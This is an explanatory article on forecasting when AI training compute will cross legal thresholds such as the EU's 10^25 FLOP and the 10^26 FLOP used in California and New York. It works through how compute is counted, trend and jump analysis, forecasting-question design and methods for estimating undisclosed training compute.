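# Forecasting when AI training compute will cross regulatory thresholds: steady growth and rare jumps

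## Training compute, legal thresholds and the difference between a trend and a jump

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions, that computers carry out to train an AI model. The models behind today's chatbots are very long lists of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts its parameters to improve the outputs, and each adjustment requires more operations.

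Lawmakers have tied legal duties to training compute. In the European Union, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Forecasting when models will pass such a threshold, and how many will, partly means extending a growth trend. The harder part is accounting for sudden jumps, both in compute and in the capabilities that lawmakers use compute to approximate.

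### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP is a count of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed. Heim and Koessler cite Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at this speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

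There are two ways to get the total, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out both. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of six. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. This is close to the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more careful count.

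The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice, typically between 20% and 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak near 10^15 FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the chips would have needed about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a normal length for a large training run.

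Lawmakers chose compute mainly because a developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release, and because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A law article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), adds that performance follows compute "with occasional surprising leaps", which matters a good deal for forecasting.

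### Reading growth on a logarithmic scale

Training compute grows by multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks AI models, puts the growth for frontier language models (the largest of their time) since 2020 at 5x a year. It gives the same rate in two other forms, a doubling every 5.2 months and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. The conversions use logarithms to base ten:

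- OOM per year = log(5) = 0.70
- doubling time = 12 months × log(2) / log(5) = 12 × 0.301 / 0.699 = 5.2 months

This kind of growth is nearly unreadable on a chart with a linear scale. If a run of 10^26 FLOP is ten centimetres high, a run of 10^23 is a tenth of a millimetre high, and years of earlier growth look flat. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same height, so constant percentage growth becomes a straight line. The time to reach a threshold is then the remaining distance divided by the growth rate. For example, 10^25 to 10^26 is one order of magnitude (OOM), so at 0.7 OOM a year the frontier covers it in 1.4 years, or about 17 months.

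Errors are also easier to handle on a log scale. If an estimate of a model's compute is wrong by a factor of two, the point is 0.3 OOM too high or too low, regardless of the model's size. That error corresponds to one doubling time, or about five months of growth.

### Trend, jump and slope change

The numbers below are invented. They give the largest training run in each of eleven years.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | As a power of ten | OOM gained in the year |
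|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 22.0 | |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 22.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 23.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 23.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 24.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 25.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 26.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 26.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 26.7 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 7.9 × 10^26 | 26.9 | 0.2 |
| 11 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 27.1 | 0.2 |

The **trend** is the steady part of growth. Through year 5 it is 0.5 OOM a year, and the points scatter around it by about 0.1 OOM. A **jump** is a sudden change of level much larger than that scatter. There is a jump in year 6, when the run is at 25.5, 1 OOM above the trend value of 24.5. Growth then returns to 0.5 OOM a year from the new level. A **slope change** is a lasting change in the rate of growth with no sudden change of level. One begins in year 9, when growth drops to 0.2 OOM a year.

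A jump moves every later crossing date, the date on which a model first passes a threshold, by the same amount for as long as the old slope holds. Without the jump, the series would have reached 10^26 in year 9. With it, the series reaches 10^26 in year 7, and later crossings also come two years early. When the slope changes to a slower one, the delay is longer for higher thresholds. Starting from year 8, the old slope would have reached 10^27 in year 9 and 10^28 in year 11. The new slope reaches them in the middle of year 10 and the middle of year 15, delays of one and a half years and four and a half years.

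AI Impacts is a research group that has searched the history of technology for sudden advances. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance substantially above an extrapolation of past progress, and measures it in years of that past progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stands at 600 units and has been rising by two a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed years means that a quiet spell followed by a catch-up does not count. The same calculation for year 6 in the table gives three years of progress in one, a two-year jump.

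AI Impacts reports only discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress, a cutoff that is too high for training compute. At 0.7 OOM a year, ten years of progress is seven OOM, or a factor of ten million. A jump of one OOM equals only about a year and a half of progress, but it is enough to take a model from one legal threshold to the next. The definition above therefore compares a jump with the usual scatter.

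In year 6, nobody can tell whether the point at 25.5 is a one-off jump or the first year of much faster growth. AI Impacts' rule of thumb is to leave the estimated growth rate roughly where it was after one surprise and to start a new trend after a second in a row.

A third possibility is that the compute record jumps but other models don't soon reach the same scale. Something like this happened in 2017, when DeepMind published two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Both used over ten times more compute than any earlier model, according to *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024). The next model at a similar scale, Google's Meena, did not appear until 2020. A forecaster who had shifted the trend line up by an order of magnitude in 2017 would have expected models over the next few years that did not appear.

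### Physical and effective compute

All the numbers so far measure **physical compute**, the operations that chips perform. Most legal thresholds count this. But lawmakers mostly care about capability, which also depends on how well a developer uses those operations. **Effective compute** accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the training methods, relative to some reference date.

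Researchers measure improvements in training efficiency by the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it by comparing two training methods. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance and the new one needs only C/f, the gain is f.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold. A year later, after a breakthrough makes its methods ten times as efficient, it trains another model with the same number of operations. The second model performs as well as one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using the old methods.

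| | Physical compute | Effective compute (reference: first model) | Above 10^25 by the legal count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Second model | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^25 | No |

Effective compute has jumped by one OOM and physical compute has not moved. A chart of physical compute would show a flat line through the most important event of the year. (The Commission can still designate a model individually if it finds equivalent capabilities, so the second model is not necessarily out of reach.)

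Better hardware works differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) writes performance p as a chain that starts from the money a developer invests, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The inner function f_h is hardware price performance, which turns dollars into operations. The outer function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which turns operations into performance. A legal threshold is set in operations, the output of f_h and the input to f_a. If chips become ten times cheaper per operation and budgets stay the same, the number of operations counted toward the threshold rises tenfold. A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency improves the performance obtained from a given number of operations but doesn't change the count.

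That leaves out how developers respond. With better methods, a developer can reach the same performance with less compute (an "access effect") or get more performance from the same compute (a "performance effect"). Under the access effect, physical compute would fall, and the developer in the example could match its first model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues find that the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to spend less on compute, so algorithmic progress has not so far lowered the trend in physical compute.

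Growth in physical compute and growth from better algorithms add on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms alone had doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 0.43 OOM a year, with a range from 0.25 to 0.80. Adding the 0.7 for physical compute gives about 1.1 OOM a year, with a range from 0.95 to 1.5. The sum is rough because the two estimates cover different years, but it shows how much less certain the growth rate of effective compute is than that of physical compute.

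A new method may be "ten times as efficient" as an older one at only one scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017, they estimate a factor of about 77. An effective-compute figure therefore depends on which old method and which scale the forecaster uses as the reference. Physical compute has other measurement problems, but it doesn't depend on that choice.

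Researchers also differ on how suddenly efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to shift gradually. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Both could be right if many modest breakthroughs average out into a smooth curve. If a few large breakthroughs account for most of the progress, extrapolating a smooth curve from past data gives too narrow a range of forecasts.

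### The forecaster's steps

The work goes in this order:

1. **Define the event.** "When will AI pass 10^26?" has no answer until the forecaster has settled whose model counts and which operations do. The EU's recital, for instance, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data along with the main training run.
2. **Measure past runs.** Few developers publish their training compute, so most of the data points are estimates, and each needs an error in OOM.
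3. **Fit the trend.** The slope, and the distance left to the line, give a first crossing date.
4. **Count models.** The first model over a line tells a regulator little about its workload. Rahman and colleagues recorded 21 new models above 10^23 FLOP in 2022 and 42 in 2023, years after AlphaGo Master had crossed that line.
5. **Look for jumps.** This means checking the past for breaks larger than the scatter, separately for physical compute and for efficiency.
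6. **Add jumps to the forecast.** A rare event needs a yearly probability and a range of sizes. Even if it barely moves the central date, it can stretch the prediction interval, the range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability.
7. **Judge the rule.** A fixed line can fail in two ways at once: growth in physical compute pushes ever more models over it, including some that are no longer near the frontier, while gains in efficiency let capable models stay underneath.

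## Turning a legal threshold into a question that can be forecast

A forecaster needs to know a compute law's numerical threshold, which operations count toward it, what event triggers a duty, and whose models the law covers. Two laws with the same threshold can differ on the other three points, and these differences can move a crossing date by months.

### The European rules

The presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP comes from Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which counts cumulative training compute. Article 52 sets the deadline for telling the authorities. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, current to 27 July 2026, the provider has two weeks from the moment the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". (The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.)

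The "becomes known" clause can make the date much earlier. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers allocate chips well before a large run, so they can estimate its total compute before they start. The Commission expects them to make that estimate and to notify the Commission then if it is above 10^25. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

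The provider of a model above 10^25 can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and if the Commission agrees, the duties that come with the threshold end. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, so "How many models are above 10^25?" and "How many models carry systemic-risk duties?" are separate questions.

The guidelines also use compute to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. The indicator is more than 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate text or speech, or to make images or video from text. This is only an indicator, so a model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech or only play chess. The 10^23 indicator counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, while the 10^25 presumption counts nearly all operations that contributed to the model's capabilities.

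Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. For a model of Llama's size, being unable to estimate the original compute would therefore lower the trigger almost fourfold. The Commission thinks few modifications qualify now but expects the number to grow.

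The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left these rules unchanged. The amending law, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, skips from Article 50 to Article 56. Its main delay applies to high-risk AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers. The Commission also keeps its power to change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can normally block within three months. A forecasting question should therefore name 10^25 rather than "the EU threshold", which could be a different number by the time the question resolves.

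### The American rules

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained broadly enough to serve many purposes) whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the total includes fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer".

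A frontier developer becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The revenue test can change a company's status without any new training. A start-up that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and first has more than $500 million in revenue in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028.

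New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The final text adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

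New York's law may differ in timing. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model and doesn't mention starting to train one. Read literally, that would bring a developer under the law only once the model exists.

Both states considered a version that would have been harder to forecast because it also depended on chip rental prices. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, based on market prices for cloud computing. New York's original text had a similar cost test. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. A model trained with that much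 compute would be covered at an assumed price of $2 an hour, for a total of $140 million, but not at $1.40 an hour, for a total of $98 million.

New York's original text also covered smaller models trained to imitate frontier models (distillation) if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A forecast under that rule would have had to include models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

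Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to an overview of American frontier-AI rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. If any of the findings are public, they could be useful evidence about undisclosed compute, though the audits don't affect when a model crosses a threshold.

No federal compute threshold is in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI after training, lists the order as revoked. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025, used the same threshold for controls on the parameters of unpublished models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

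The most relevant bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a federal version of the California and New York laws. He says it would permanently override state rules and apply a full licensing scheme only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. The bill is not law, but if it passed, the state filings that a forecaster planned to use as evidence might stop.

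| Rule | Number | What counts | Triggering event | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | More than 10^25 | All training stages, including fine-tuning and non-public synthetic data | Model meets the threshold, or it becomes known that it will; notice within two weeks | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose indicator | More than 10^23 | Operations that directly contribute to parameter updates | Placing on the EU market | Providers of models that generate language, or images or video from text |
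| EU guidelines, modified models | More than a third of the original's compute | Operations used for the modification | The modification, for a model on the EU market | Companies that modify another provider's model |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Integer and floating-point operations, including fine-tuning | Start of training for developer status; deployment for the public report | Frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in revenue |
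| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 | Integer and floating-point operations | Having trained the model for developer status; deployment for the public report | Frontier developers whose models are available in New York; more duties for large ones |

### Several dates for one training run

Suppose that in 2027 a company plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and its chips together perform 10^24 a day. It intends to sell the model in Europe and the United States.

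| Date | What happens | Legal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company allocates chips and estimates the total | EU notification due by 15 February |
| 1 March | Training starts | The company is a frontier developer in California |
| 11 March | The count passes 10^25 | The model meets the EU threshold |
| 9 June | The count passes 10^26 | The model meets the size test in California and New York |
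| 29 June | The main run ends | The company "has trained" a frontier model |
| 1 September | The company releases the model | Public reports due in both states; placing on the EU market |

Any of these dates is a defensible answer to "When did the company cross the threshold?" The start of training and the release are six months apart, and at 0.7 OOM a year the frontier grows by 0.35 OOM in that time, a factor of about 2.2. Two forecasters who agree about the trend could therefore publish dates six months apart.

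Release is usually the easiest event for outsiders to date, because developers announce releases but rarely announce when a training run started. Most historical data on training compute also use publication or release dates, so a trend fitted to them predicts releases. To forecast when training will start, a forecaster has to subtract the lag between start and release, which may change as runs get longer or developers do more testing.

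The question also has to specify which models count. If it asks about the first model anywhere to cross the threshold, the answer depends entirely on the largest training run, so a single unusual project can decide it. AlphaGo Master, for instance, only played Go and would fall outside the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. A question about "any AI model" could resolve because of a model that no regulator would ever hear about.

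Forecasting when a particular developer will cross a threshold requires an estimate of how far it is from the frontier. If its largest training run is 0.5 OOM smaller than the leader's and both grow at 0.7 OOM a year, it will cross any threshold eight to nine months after the leader. Strategy matters more in forecasts for one developer than for the industry as a whole, because one company can decide to stop scaling for a while.

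A question about how many models or developers will cross a threshold by a given date depends on all the models near the threshold, not just the largest, and the forecaster has to define what counts as one model. Under the EU guidelines, everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run belongs to the same model, so three successive versions built on one run count as one. California and New York require a new public report for each substantially modified version, so counting reports would give three for the same versions.

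### What goes into the count

**Post-training** is everything a developer does to improve a model after pre-training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that worked. The compute used counts toward the cumulative total, so a model can cross a threshold after release. Suppose a model is released at 7 × 10^24 operations and each major update adds 2 × 10^24. The first update brings the total to 9 × 10^24. The second, perhaps a year after release, brings it to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers to keep monitoring the total.

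A forecaster who counts only pre-training would miss that crossing. But counting everything a developer's chips do would give too high a total, because the Commission excludes testing and evaluation, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It also excludes calculations repeated only to save memory, which an estimate based on chip usage can easily include.

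**Synthetic data** is training material that an AI model generates, and it can outweigh the training itself. Take a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its own training uses

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose one trillion of those tokens came from a larger model with 400 billion parameters, which wrote ten trillion tokens so that the developer could keep the best tenth. At two operations per parameter for each token, the writing took

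2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards. Generating the data took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small model took 4.5 × 10^24, so the total is 1.25 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. If the developer had used synthetic data that was already public, only the 4.5 × 10^24 would count. The compute used to train the larger model doesn't count in either case.

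The Commission's rule on synthetic data is hard to apply to real models because outsiders usually don't know how much data a developer generated and discarded. SB 53 has no comparable rule, so a forecasting question based on its compute threshold has to set one.

**Merged models** combine the parameters of two or more existing models, for example by averaging them. Under the guidelines, a merged model's training compute includes that of all the original models, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produces a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that merges models trained by others would probably not become a provider under the one-third indicator, because merging takes almost no compute. Merging could therefore increase the number of models above 10^25 FLOP without adding any providers, which is a good reason to count models and providers separately.

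The EU and California treat **internal-only models** differently. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service provided to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps engineers with experimental work might still be excluded. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training, whatever it later does with the model, and a large developer must report on risks from internal use. The public report is due only at deployment, so outsiders may not learn that an internal model exists.

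None of the rules in Ansari's survey imposes duties based on **inference**, the computation a model uses when it answers users. Ansari points out that a developer can get more capability from a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. In Europe, however, inference used to generate synthetic data counts toward training compute if the data goes into training and isn't public.

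The guidelines count each operation in full, whatever its numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less exact numbers, so a developer that switches to lower precision can reach a threshold sooner on the same chips.

### A question for 10^26 FLOP

"When will the first model pass 10^26?" is no longer a useful question. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was 0.42 OOM below the line. At 0.7 OOM a year the frontier covers that distance in about seven months, which puts the first crossing in early 2025. How many companies have crossed is still open, and it matters for the California and New York laws, whose duties fall on developers. A question about it could read:

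> How many developers will have released at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations by 31 December 2027?

It needs these terms:

1. A developer is a company together with its affiliates. A company that adapts someone else's model counts only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.
2. The model must be able to generate text and perform a wide range of tasks.
3. Release means the first time that customers or the public, in any country, can use the model through an app, a programming interface or a download. Internal use and closed testing don't count.
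4. The total includes pre-training, post-training and the generation of non-public synthetic data. It leaves out evaluation, failed experiments and the training of any other model. If a published figure has no breakdown, it stands as it is.
5. The first source is a figure from the developer, in a public document or a public regulatory filing. If there is none, the question uses the central estimate in Epoch AI's database of models on 31 March 2028.
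6. If Epoch AI has no estimate either, three judges named in advance each make one from public evidence, and the median decides.
7. Changes to any law after the question opens have no effect on it.

The sixth term deals with undisclosed compute. Treating a model without a published figure as below the line would mostly measure whether developers disclose their compute, although it would be the simplest alternative. The three months between the deadline and the resolution date give researchers time to estimate the compute of models released at the end of December.

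Official records are of limited use as a source. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protections for trade secrets, but not the providers' notifications, which contain compute estimates to two significant figures. The list also concerns 10^25 rather than 10^26, includes models that the Commission designated on other grounds, and omits models whose providers successfully argued against their inclusion. It could also grow suddenly for legal reasons, because models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Many old models could therefore be added that summer with no change in training.

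California's public reports are useful evidence that a developer considers itself covered. But a company can publish a similar report for a model below 10^26, so a report is weaker evidence that a particular model crossed the threshold.

Using a central estimate will misclassify some models near the threshold. Suppose a model's estimated training compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.18 OOM above the threshold, and the error is normally distributed on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, a factor of two. The estimate is then 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold, so the probability that the model's true compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP is about 72%. Under the fifth term, the model still counts as a full crossing.

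A stricter question could require 90% confidence that a model is over the threshold. The central estimate would then have to be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, which is 0.38 OOM, or 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer whose training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year would need another six or seven months to reach that level. The Commission accepts estimates from providers that are accurate to within 30%, which is equivalent to about two or three months of growth. A developer could therefore resolve the question with much less ambiguity by publishing a rough estimate of its training compute.

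## Estimating the compute of models already trained

Developers of large closed models rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can count operations from the model's size and data, multiply the hardware's total peak speed by its utilisation and the training time, or work backwards from benchmark scores. In *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, Epoch AI prefers counting operations where the details exist, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation. It uses benchmark scores for models with few published details.

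### Counting operations

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens is a shortcut for adding up the arithmetic in every layer of a model. Epoch AI adds up every layer for the original 2017 Transformer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut, with 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens, gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is over a third too high. The difference comes from about 62 million parameters in a lookup table that turns words into lists of numbers and does almost no arithmetic. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables hold a tiny share of them, so the shortcut works well.

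A much larger error is possible with **mixture-of-experts** models, which divide many of their parameters into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

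The model's training compute is about half the EU threshold, but counting all 235 billion parameters would give an estimate of 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

The method fails when a developer withholds either number or gives it too vaguely. For example, "trillions" of training tokens, a kind of vague description that Epoch AI mentions, could mean two trillion or twenty.

### Multiplying out the hardware

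The hardware method needs chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation. For Llama 3.1 405B, Buntz (2025), in *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 3*, gives about 31 million hours on H100 chips. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation:

(3.1 × 10^7 hours) × 3,600 seconds × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate from parameters and tokens was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It agrees with the hardware-based estimate to within 0.07 orders of magnitude, and the two would match exactly if average utilisation were 34%. Restarts and later training stages could easily account for the difference.

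Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is harder to estimate because xAI has not published the number of parameters or training tokens. Buntz, citing Wikipedia, reports around 200 million GPU-hours. This is physically plausible, since the 100,000 chips in the first phase of xAI's Memphis data centre would have needed 83 days. The compute estimate also depends on the chips' utilisation and on whether xAI trained with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, since an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers.

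| Number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 30% utilisation | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. With 200 million GPU-hours, that would require 65% utilisation at 16 bits, well above the usual 30–50%, or 32% at 8 bits, which is within that range. Elon Musk said that pre-training took ten times the compute of Grok-2, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's figure for Grok-2 is 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so this cruder method gives about 3 × 10^26 for Grok-3. All of these figures are above 10^26. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first model in its data to pass that threshold. This fits the trend from Llama 3.1 405B, which implied a crossing in early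 2025.

Peak speeds on data sheets can also mislead. The H100 figure in Buntz's table is 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, four times the 16-bit speed used here. It is for 8-bit numbers and assumes the chip skips some multiplications by zero, a feature developers don't normally use in training.

If only the cost of a training run is public, a forecaster can convert dollars into chip-hours, and then chip-hours into FLOP. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At an assumed $30 million, $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that is 15 million hours and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Anthropic also told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a note that Willison quotes on his blog, that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model. That is enough for anyone who only needs to know which side of the American threshold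 the model is on, although it doesn't include an estimate.

Some hardware estimates depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, starting from the Grok-3 figure and assuming how much xAI scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. If the Grok-3 figure is too high, the Grok 4 figure probably is too, so the two should not count as independent evidence when fitting a trend.

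### Working backwards from benchmark scores

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so a score contains some information about compute. Epoch AI uses it in four steps:

1. Collect scores on several benchmarks for models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) of score against compute.
3. Read off the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question.
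4. Take the median across benchmarks.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that on one benchmark

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(x − 24)))

where x is the base-ten logarithm of training compute. A score of 80% corresponds to x = 24.92, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a score of 85% to x = 25.16, or 1.4 × 10^25. Five percentage points are enough to move the model across the EU threshold. Near the top the curve is flatter still. Going from 95% to 96% raises the estimate by more than 40%, so a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved can't say much about their compute.

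Better training methods are a more serious problem because they raise scores without using more operations. Epoch AI therefore fits its curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later model, because the estimate would probably have been too high. It also excludes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra computation on each answer.

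In the earlier example of a tenfold gain in efficiency, the benchmark method would put the second model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^24, and the chart would show a tenfold jump in physical compute that never took place. Tests for jumps in physical compute should therefore exclude estimates based on benchmark scores. Epoch AI similarly advises against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since the scores would be on both sides of the comparison.

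### How large the errors are

Epoch AI measured the method's accuracy with a leave-one-out test. It hid the known compute of one model or family at a time, fitted the curves to the rest and estimated the hidden value. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

Five of the seven published estimates were too high, including both that fell on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. The estimate for Qwen-2 was close (3.4 × 10^24 against a true 3.0 × 10^24), while the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Seven cases are too few to prove a bias, but false positives look like a greater risk than false negatives.

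The chance that a model is above a threshold follows in the same way as for the 10^26 question, once the average error is converted into a standard deviation. If errors are again normal on the logarithmic scale and centred on zero, their average size is about 0.8 standard deviations, so:

- average error = log(2.2) = 0.34 OOM
- standard deviation = 0.34 / 0.80 = 0.43 OOM

A model with an estimate of 7 × 10^24 FLOP is 0.155 orders of magnitude, or 0.36 standard deviations, below 10^25, so there is about a 36% chance that its true compute is above that threshold. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the gap is 0.30 orders of magnitude, or 0.70 standard deviations, and the chance is about 24%.

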